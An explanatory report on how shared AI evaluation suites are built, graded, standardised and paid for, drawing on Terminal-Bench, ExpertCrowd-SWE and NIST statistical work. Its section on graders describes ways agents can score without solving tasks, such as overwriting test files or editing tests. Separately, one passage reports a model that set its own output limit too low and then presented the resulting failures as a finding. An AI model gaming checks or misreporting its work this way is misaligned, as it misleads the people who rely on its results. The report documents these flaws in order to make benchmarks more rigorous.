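# Shared AI Evaluation Suites: How They Are Built, Adopted as Standards and Kept Trustworthy

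## What is a shared evaluation suite, and why call it an asset?

An *evaluation suite* is a maintained set of tasks for measuring what AI models can do, along with the graders, the code that runs the tasks and the rules for reporting results. It becomes *shared* when organisations other than its makers run it, so that one laboratory's score can be compared with another's. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, buyers consult them before choosing one, and governments use them to judge how capable new systems are. A *benchmark* is a single named test with fixed tasks and scoring, and a suite may hold one benchmark or dozens. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) defines benchmarking in general as comparing metrics for programs, models or systems to assess their relative performance.

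### From prompt to score

Suppose a benchmark asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon. The question and its options are the *task*, or item. The *grader* decides whether an answer counts as correct, and here it is an answer key that holds the letter B. The *harness* is the software that sends tasks to a model, collects its answers and computes the score. In this example, it also adds a standard instruction about how to format the answer before sending the question.

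Models rarely answer a multiple-choice question with only a letter. A model may write a paragraph about nitrogen and finish with "Answer: B". Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, scores multiple-choice benchmarks by pattern matching. A program searches the reply for a letter in the expected place and compares it with the answer key. A match scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. A model that writes "nitrogen" but omits the letter can lose a point for a correct answer, unless the pattern allows for it.

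*Reporting rules* fix the remaining choices. Artificial Analysis generally counts only the first attempt (called *pass@1*) and puts no worked examples in the prompt. It sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value. These details affect scores. The research group Epoch AI ran one model 16 times on the same benchmark and got a mean score of 0.55, plus or minus 0.03, but other testers had published different scores. Epoch AI attributed the discrepancy to evaluation settings but could not easily tell which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt and the temperature.

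An *agent* task has more parts. An agent is a model that works in steps with tools, such as a computer's command line. The open-source benchmark Terminal-Bench is made up of such tasks. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the results page of another independent tester, reproduces one of the 89. The agent must train a small text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews. The classifier file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent does not see, and be saved under a set name in a set location.

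On disk, the task is a directory of files. Harbor's *Overview*, the documentation of the framework on which newer versions of Terminal-Bench run, lists an instruction, a recipe for the environment, a test script and a reference solution, which proves that someone can do the job. A trial then goes as follows:

1. The harness starts a container, a sealed-off computer system that is identical for every model.
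2. The agent reads the instruction and types commands. It might train a classifier, find that the file is too large, shrink it and train again.
3. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the test script inspects what is left in the container: whether the file exists, how big it is, how well it classifies the unseen reviews.
4. The script writes a number, the reward, to a file, and the harness averages the rewards over all tasks.

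Vals AI gives credit only if every test passes, so a classifier with an accuracy of 0.61 gets none. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score on its list, 87.64%, or 78 of the 89 tasks.

The quiz question lacked a *scaffold*, the program that turns a model into an agent by passing its commands to the computer and the results back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score measures the scaffold and the model together. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 show how much this can matter. Vals AI measured 76.4% with Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, and 57.3% with OpenAI's Codex. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard has the opposite order, with 78.2% for Terminus 2 and 83.4% for Codex. The two testers' Codex scores therefore differ by 26 points, even though the model is the same and the scaffold is nominally the same. Time limits, software versions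 or effort settings could each be responsible, and readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

Finally, a suite may have a *held-out set* of tasks, which the maintainer keeps private so that developers cannot train models on them. For instance, Artificial Analysis runs 657 unpublished tasks from AutomationBench, Zapier's test of office-software workflows.

### Five terms that people mix up

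News reports often use "benchmark" for all of the following.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | One named test with fixed tasks and fixed scoring | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Suite | A maintained set of one or more benchmarks, with graders, code and reporting rules | The nine evaluations behind Artificial Analysis's index |
| Harness | The software that runs the tasks and computes the score | Harbor |
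| Leaderboard | A public ranking of results | Terminal-Bench's list of agent, model, date and accuracy with its margin of error |
| Composite index | One number calculated from several benchmarks | The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |

The composite index needs the most care because it combines results from several tests. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, gives 25% of the weight to each of four areas: knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so a model that passes 60% of its tasks gains 6 index points. AA-Briefcase, which uses simulated office projects, has a weight of 15%. Its result is an Elo rating, as used in chess, calculated largely from judges' comparisons of pairs of submissions. The company puts this rating on the same scale by computing (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limiting the result to between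 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and adds 3.75 points.

All of these weights and conversions are judgements about what matters. When version 5 launched, the top two models scored 58 and 57, and a modest change in the weights could plausibly have reversed their order.

### From speech tests to ImageNet

Benchmarks began as a way to compare computers before buying one. Customers ran standard programs on competing machines, which was fairly common practice by 1976, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). One weakness of this method remains. Vendors may tune their hardware to the benchmark and neglect the work it leaves out, as von Laszewski and colleagues note.

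In AI, the practice took hold through government funding. In the mid-1980s, many sponsors were wary of a field that had promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, proposed stricter evaluation to address their doubts. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, recounts how Wayne enlisted the US standards institute NIST to create shared speech data and judged the programme by results on that data. One early product was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. A prototype was released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already split into training and test sets. The arrangement became known as the *common task framework*, in which enrolled competitors attempt the same task using public training data and a referee scores the results.

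The chapter quotes the speech researcher Kenneth Church, who saw two benefits. Sponsors could measure progress from year to year, and researchers could hill-climb by making a small change, testing it and keeping it if the score rose. People who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon running their own tests every hour.

Accounts differ on how the tests affected AI as a whole. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that AI systems could not beat simpler statistical methods on DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, and that the result helped bring on 25 lean years. *Datasets* places the funding winter before the programme and credits Wayne with getting speech research moving again. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) also supports the more favourable view, arguing that shared challenges repeatedly took recognition of faces,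 fingerprints, irises, voices and text from poor to human-level performance, long before today's neural networks. The accounts are compatible if the tests discredited one approach to AI while helping to advance the statistical methods that replaced it.

ImageNet came next. It is a huge collection of photographs labelled by some 49,000 online workers in 167 countries. A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 asked programs to sort photographs from it into 1,000 categories. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network, AlexNet, beat the other entries by a wide margin, and first industrial laboratories and then most of the research world moved to deep learning. By then a new method won acceptance largely by beating the best existing score on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the field's "iron rule", a phrase it borrows from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt.

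### Why a crude practice worked

Hardt, who has written a book on the subject, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he explains that the mistake was to ignore statistics. A test set is supposed to be locked away, because anyone who repeatedly tunes a model against it will end up fitting its quirks. Researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years, which in theory should have made the scores worthless.

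The ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, although a model's accuracy does not, even when the datasets are similar. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agree with rankings on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, and a ranking is enough for hill climbing, since a researcher with two designs only needs to know which is better.

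A recent audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Benchmarks as Software* by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, fits this pattern. It found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, yet the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Stanford AIMS Lab calls the two uses of a benchmark *compass and certificate*. A compass gives a direction, and a certificate vouches for a level of ability. The lab says that defenders of benchmarks usually have the compass in mind and critics the certificate. It adds that even the compass needs its own evidence, because a faulty one sends a whole field in the wrong direction.

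That worry concerns *construct validity*, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Of ImageNet's 1,000 contest categories, 118 were breeds of dog and three were kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). A high score was good evidence that a system could assign those labels, but weaker evidence that it could "see". Iranmanesh (2026) argues more broadly that a dominant criterion favours whatever it can measure, and that the omissions are easy to overlook while the system appears to work.

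Hardt does not expect the earlier luck with benchmarks to continue with language models. These models train on vast amounts of web text that testers cannot inspect, so testers cannot tell which models have already trained on the test material. *Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. It can distort rankings as well as scores, since a weaker model may have had more practice on the test material. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice material before the test. Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile, and adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, testers use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. When the new model is at least as good as the judge, the best statistical correction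 for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers would.

### What lasts and what wears out

A shared evaluation suite is an asset because it is costly to build but yields value over time. Anthropic's engineers say that the costs of their internal tests are visible at the start, while the benefits accumulate later and are easy to miss. Once a suite exists, each new model can be compared with all the earlier ones for little more than the cost of a run.

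Anyone can copy part of this value. Anthropic considers a task sound if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Writing such a task and checking that its grader accepts every valid solution takes skilled labour, but once the tasks and graders are public, others can download them, as they can all of Terminal-Bench with a single command. A *human baseline*, the score that people reach on the same tasks, is nearly as easy to copy, but it is of little use for other tasks. *Datasets* notes that people recognise essentially all the handwritten digits in MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, while an earlier set from the US Postal Service contains a fair number that look unreadable to humans. An error rate of 2% would be poor by human standards on MNIST but might be excellent on the Postal Service set, so whoever builds a new suite has to pay people to take it.

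Years of comparable scores are hard to duplicate, because a newcomer would have to run the old models again and developers have withdrawn some of them. Keeping scores comparable also requires restraint in updating the suite. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back updates so that its index would stay stable through a run of major launches, and when it overhauled the index in October, it introduced a separate Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale. Reputation is just as hard to duplicate. Vals AI says it adopted Terminal-Bench partly because developers increasingly reported results on it, an advantage that an exact copy under a new name would have lacked.

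Sealed items are scarce for a different reason: they become less useful as they are exposed. A maintainer can't make a published question secret again, and even a score reveals a little about the items behind it. Netflix allowed for this in its 2006–2009 contest to predict film ratings. It kept about three million ratings secret, computed the running leaderboard from half of them and used the other half only to choose the winner. Secrecy is still incomplete today, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the questions there. Public tasks have even less protection. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because solutions were circulating. Artificial Analysis has responded by raising the share of its index that rests on private tests or withheld answers from 20% to 40% in September 2026 and to 60% in October.

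Benchmarks also become less difficult as models improve, and keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this. A benchmark is *saturated* when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. MNIST was saturated long ago, with accuracies of about 99.87%. Terminal-Bench applies the term to single tasks, counting a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Artificial Analysis called GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, "exceptional" when it announced the benchmark's removal, and Anthropic has described SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, as nearing saturation. Replacements have to be tasks that the best current models fail and that someone can still grade. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) observes that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores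 than for creating such tests.

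## How is a suite built so that its scores mean something?

Suite builders have a method, though few follow all of it. They define an ability, collect tasks that require it, write a grader, test the grader, ask experts to review the result, measure how well people do, set the difficulty and decide which tasks to publish. Each step prevents a particular kind of error. ExpertCrowd-SWE, a benchmark of 100 coding tasks that the freelance network Toptal released in November 2026, is a good example because its paper, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), describes almost every step.

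### Defining the ability and finding the tasks

If a benchmark doesn't clearly define what it measures, readers can conclude more from a score than the tasks support. GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school maths word problems, which its makers offered as a probe of "informal reasoning". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider it a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but find it less clear that the scores reflect logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension, so Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires. Arithmetic slips are another confounder. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, and Bean and colleagues suggest building one into the benchmark so that every tester uses the same set-up.

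Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and narrowed these by keyword and with an AI screener. Then 29 experts assessed the 445 papers using a questionnaire. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are. About 61% described an ability with several parts, which the reviewers would rather see measured separately. These percentages are approximate because experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

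ExpertCrowd-SWE tests only whether an agent, given a short request and an offline copy of a codebase, can produce a change that an expert maintainer's grader accepts. This leaves out much of an engineer's job, such as asking a client what a vague request means.

The next step is to choose the tasks, which are always a sample of the possible ones. A sample taken for convenience can be unrepresentative. AIME, an American school mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a good AIME score therefore does not predict how well a model handles large numbers, where models perform poorly. About 12% of the benchmarks in their review relied on convenient data alone, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

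GitHub, the main public host of open-source software, is a convenient source of coding tasks. The original SWE-bench took bug fixes from GitHub and reused the tests that came with each fix. Models may have trained on those fixes, and the tests were written for one particular fix, so they can reject other correct ones. OpenAI's audits of two later versions found evidence of both problems. Vrdoljak and colleagues instead had engineers write new change requests for codebases they knew well. The engineers could not use bugs that someone had already fixed in public, or any code belonging to an employer or client. They could use AI to help set up the environment, but not to come up with the idea or the solution. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines of code.

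The makers also compared their tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. A weaker form of contamination is still possible. The codebases are public, so models have probably trained on the code around each task, even if not on the change itself.

### Writing a grader and trying to fool it

A grader can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two conditions that an agent benchmark must meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade shows that the agent solved the task. They built a checklist around these conditions, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, and applied it to ten benchmarks.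 Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

Some of the flaws were simple oversights with large effects:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service), airline part | Doing nothing counted as success on impossible requests | A do-nothing agent scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding) | Agents could overwrite the test files | 100% was possible without solving any task |
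| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests varied the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignored irrelevant extra text and accepted some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer), Chrome part | Live websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

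τ-bench deliberately included impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, which a good agent should refuse. The grader only checked that the booking data had stayed the same, so an agent that returned nothing passed these tasks. It beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

The checklist covers each of these faults. Builders should wipe the environment between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, freeze anything that could change after release and investigate odd results in trial runs. Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delays. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that the database had paused, so agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a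 query. This flaw alone had inflated scores by 32.5%.

ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, so its grader is more elaborate than a single pass/fail test. For each task, the author lists criteria (ten in the median task) and gives each a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. Every criterion gets a score *c* between 0 and 1. The author can also mark some criteria as *blockers*, which a change must pass to earn full credit, and add *gates*, which are preconditions with no weight of their own. The score of a run is then:

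- 0, if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σ*wc* and a cap, if a blocker fails;
- Σ*wc*, otherwise.

If an agent's change earns 0.85 on the weighted criteria but fails a blocker that caps the score at 0.60, it scores 0.60. If the agent also violated a gate by editing the project's own tests, the change scores 0. Most criteria check what the software does from the outside, so that different implementations can all earn full credit.

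Before agents see a task, the makers test its grader on changes whose correct scores they already know. The author's reference solution must score exactly 1.0. The untouched code and a change that only adds a comment must both score 0. A reference solution that scores below 1.0 suggests that one of the tests fails correct work, and untouched code that scores above 0 means the grader gives points for no work, as in τ-bench. The makers keep the reference solution and the grader in a folder that the agent has no permission to read, which guards against the SWE-Lancer problem.

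These checks cover only the extremes, so nearly half of the tasks also come with *control patches*, prepared changes that the grader must classify correctly. Of these tasks, 42 have lazy patches, which do little or nothing and must score low. Adversarial patches, included in 30 tasks, cheat (for example by editing the tests or writing special code for the grader's inputs) and must fail. Alternative correct solutions, included in 35 tasks, must pass.

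The alternative solutions matter most for fairness. The same engineer writes the request, the solution and the grader, so a perfect score for the reference solution does not prove that someone else could tell from the request what the grader requires. The other 65 tasks have no alternative solutions, so they depend more heavily on a reviewer to notice when a request does not make those requirements clear.

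Much of this testing can be automated. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a set of 50 tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Five AI models write tests for each program in up to 15 separate attempts. Vetto keeps a test only if the original program passes it and a dummy program fails it. It then removes duplicates, because ten tests of the same behaviour would give ten times the credit for it. Other AI agents try to get high scores by cheating, and people make the final decision on each task.

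Some qualities, such as whether code is easy to maintain, can't be checked with a test script. Builders can have an AI model judge them instead, and about 17% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used an AI judge for at least part of the score. But AI judges can miss flaws. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a faked 3D image. A judge can catch the fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry, and a model that cannot reliably operate the software won't do that. The paper also cites OpenAI's figures for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, which show that the automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 points less often than the experts agree with each other. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses AI judges in ten tasks, for less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight.

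### Review, human baselines and difficulty

Expert review is meant to catch problems that a script would miss, such as an unclear request or a hidden demand. At Toptal, a task's author first submits a short draft with the request, the exact version of the code and a grading plan, and may build the task only once a reviewer approves the draft. Drafts that almost meet the standard are rejected. Recorded reasons for rejecting submissions include untested reference solutions, weak graders, tasks that were too small and one impossible task. After the build, a senior engineer checks everything again, including trial runs by AI models. Of the 39 experts who contributed, 17 have tasks in the final set.

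A human baseline keeps readers from calling a score high or low without knowing how people would do. It can also expose broken tasks, because a task that no expert can solve may be faulty. Only about 32% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with people. A reference solution is a weak substitute because it proves only that one engineer who knew the codebase could make the change, while the agents are new to it. A fair comparison would require engineers new to the code to work from the same request as the agents, under a time limit.

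Tasks must be hard enough to leave room for scores to rise, or the benchmark is saturated when it is released. ExpertCrowd-SWE's rules allow a task to be hard because it involves several parts of the codebase, a real trade-off, an unwritten convention that the agent could discover, or an early decision that affects later work. The rules forbid making a task hard by leaving out a necessary fact or by using a grader that accepts only one design that the request never mentions. Authors run each task five times with a strong model, Claude Opus 5. If all five runs score zero, they must check the grader, because a broken grader gives the same result as a very hard task.

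The makers then chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current leading models. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer but changes what its scores mean. A model that scores 60% on these tasks might do much better on an ordinary week's requests. The selection could also put the models the makers used to choose the tasks at a disadvantage, because it keeps the tasks those models happened to fail. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* raises a related doubt about APEX-Agents, a set of tasks written by bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Reviewers used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how far this took them from real work.

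The makers released 24 tasks so that outsiders can inspect the method, and held out the other 76 to limit contamination. As a result, outsiders cannot examine three-quarters of the graders. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit the grading on a sample of runs.

### What seven models scored

Toptal ran seven models five times on each task in October 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid run on one task, which left 3,495 scored runs. The margins in this table are 95% intervals.

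| Model | Score (%) | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 ± 4.3 | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 ± 3.3 | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 ± 3.7 | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
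| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 ± 3.5 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Because the suite gives partial credit, Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% even though only about a quarter of its runs earned full credit. Partial credit also helps tell the weaker models apart. Under pass/fail grading, the bottom four would have scored between 1% and 4%, but in the published scores Gemini is clearly ahead of the other three.

Of the two leaders, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks, which suits a user who can run several attempts and check them. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, which matters more to someone who needs the first attempt to be right. It also took fewer steps, with a median of 33 per run against 160 for Opus 5.5.

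Blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of runs, and gates set the scores of another 2.3% to zero. Without these rules, Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9 points higher, but the ranking would have been the same. The rules can have a much greater effect on single tasks. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a program that manages queues of work, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

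Two details of the results call for caution. First, Toptal excluded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output length, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini. A user would probably regard many of those runs as failures. In the worst case, with all 27 counted as zeros, Opus 5.5 would have scored roughly 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra, though unfinished work can still earn partial credit. Second, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on the hardest task, an addition to a compiler called CirC. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to inspect such outliers. The reference solution proves that the task is possible, but such uniformly low scores could also mean that the request omits a requirement that the grader checks.

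### How large a gap counts?

Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The basic calculation is short. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* pass/fail tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 500 tasks and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 3.5 points. The difference between two independently measured scores has a larger standard error, √(1.8² + 1.8²) or about 2.5 points, so the gap must be about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Small benchmarks are much less precise. Opus 5.5 solved 78 of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which gives a score with a margin of about 7 points either way.

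The formula treats each task as a separate random draw. A model may pass or fail tasks together if they share an author or a codebase, in which case the true margin is wider. This could affect ExpertCrowd-SWE, where each author supplied about six tasks on average.

Testers can often measure the difference between two models more precisely by comparing them task by task. Suppose two models attempt the same 500 tasks and score 80% and 77%. Both solve 365 of the tasks and both fail 80, so those 445 tasks don't contribute to the difference. Of the remaining 55, the better model solves 35 and the other solves 20. Comparing the models task by task reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.6 points to about 1.5, which makes the 3-point gap just large enough to be statistically significant. Pairing works because some tasks are hard for all models, so an unlucky selection of hard tasks lowers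 both scores and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

How much it helps depends on the correlation *r* between the two models' results on each task:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂).

For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the standard errors are 2.4 and 2.8 points, and *r* is 0.42. Pairing reduces the margin on their difference from about 7.2 points to 5.5. Their scores differ by only 3.6 points, so the benchmark doesn't show which model is better. It does separate both of them from Claude Fable 5.1, Fable from Gemini, and Gemini from the bottom three. Readers can make paired comparisons themselves only if the tester publishes results for each task.

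Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated that scores had a margin of error of 0.4 to 1.9 points if the runs were repeated on the same tasks, and 3.3 to 5.5 points if the suite used a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. Running the models again would therefore not settle which of the top models is best. Some leaderboards report only the smaller margin, which makes their rankings look more certain than they are.

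The two margins apply to different quantities, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on this fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the set. The report, which the US standards institute NIST published as NIST AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages).

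The common method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, this gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ reliably on a particular benchmark even when there is too little evidence to conclude that they differ on similar questions in general.

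The report's main proposal is to use *generalized linear mixed models*, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, such a model gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty.

The equation gives a system with an ability of 1 a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Evaluators estimate abilities and difficulties by fitting the equation to the answers of many systems. In NIST's tests, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. It also requires more assumptions about the data, which evaluators can check only in part.

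The estimated difficulties also show that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels did not predict these estimates well. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or some of the labels are wrong.

The method can also separate two kinds of variation that an average hides: variation between questions and variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid logic. On the tables, a model's results tended to be consistent across attempts at the same question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, results varied more between attempts. Extra attempts would therefore do more to steady the logic score, while the table score would benefit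 more from extra questions.

### What do the scores predict?

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and those results should agree more with each other than with results from tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If several maths benchmarks rank models in unrelated orders, they can't all be measuring mathematical reasoning.

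ExpertCrowd-SWE gets a mixed result on the first check. Its closest relative is DeepSWE, which also uses original coding tasks in real codebases. Both rank Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is third on DeepSWE, less than a point behind the leader, and sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE, 35 points behind. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that their benchmark detects differences that others miss. They may be right, but a wide spread alone is not evidence of validity. Part of the spread could come from the tools, because DeepSWE gives every model the same single tool, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives each model the tools its developer designed for it.

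A more direct check is to compare scores with performance at real work. Epoch AI has done this with tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output against the standard they expect of colleagues, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

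They consider a score of 65% a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, did not predict these results closely. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Fable 5.1 was behind it, but the two models tied on the office tasks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra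 at real work?* that Epoch tried six models, including these two, on real tasks from its office, and none met the employee standard.

The October tie is only weak evidence against the index, because the test had just 11 tasks. If scores vary from task to task about as much as on ExpertCrowd-SWE, a test that small can separate two models only when they are some 15 to 20 points apart. Still, benchmark scores could plausibly diverge from performance on real work. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Mowshowitz, who collected users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

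One result on the office tasks changed how Epoch works. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates that task and has dropped it from the test.

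## What does a suite cost, and what is it worth next to model development?

Building a suite takes several kinds of skilled labour. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, give the example of testing whether a model can pick out medical terms in Mexican health records. The test needs a practising clinician to specify the right answers, a machine learning engineer to turn them into a data format and a scoring rule, a statistician to choose a representative sample, and a developer to package everything so it runs reliably. Very few people can do all four jobs, so most projects need a team.

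Suite makers seldom publish their budgets, but a rough calculation gives the scale. If each of 100 coding tasks takes 30 hours to write and 10 hours to review, and experts charge $100 an hour, the tasks cost $400,000, not counting rejected drafts.

A human baseline can cost more per task than writing the task. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills from the evaluation group METR, has seven tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. Experts made 71 attempts to set its baseline, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of costs from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. At $100 an hour, those attempts would cost up to about $57,000 for 568 hours of work, or $8,000 per task. That is twice the assumed cost of writing and reviewing one of the coding tasks.

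### What each run costs

Once a suite exists, testing each new model on it still costs money for computing. The figures below, all from Hugging Face, are for testing one model or agent once.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | All the airline customer-service tasks | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 coding tasks | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that require tools such as a web browser | $7.80–$2,829 |
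| MLE-bench | 75 machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers from scratch | about $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because developers charge very different prices for their models and some scaffolds make a model read and write far more text than others. Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better score. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

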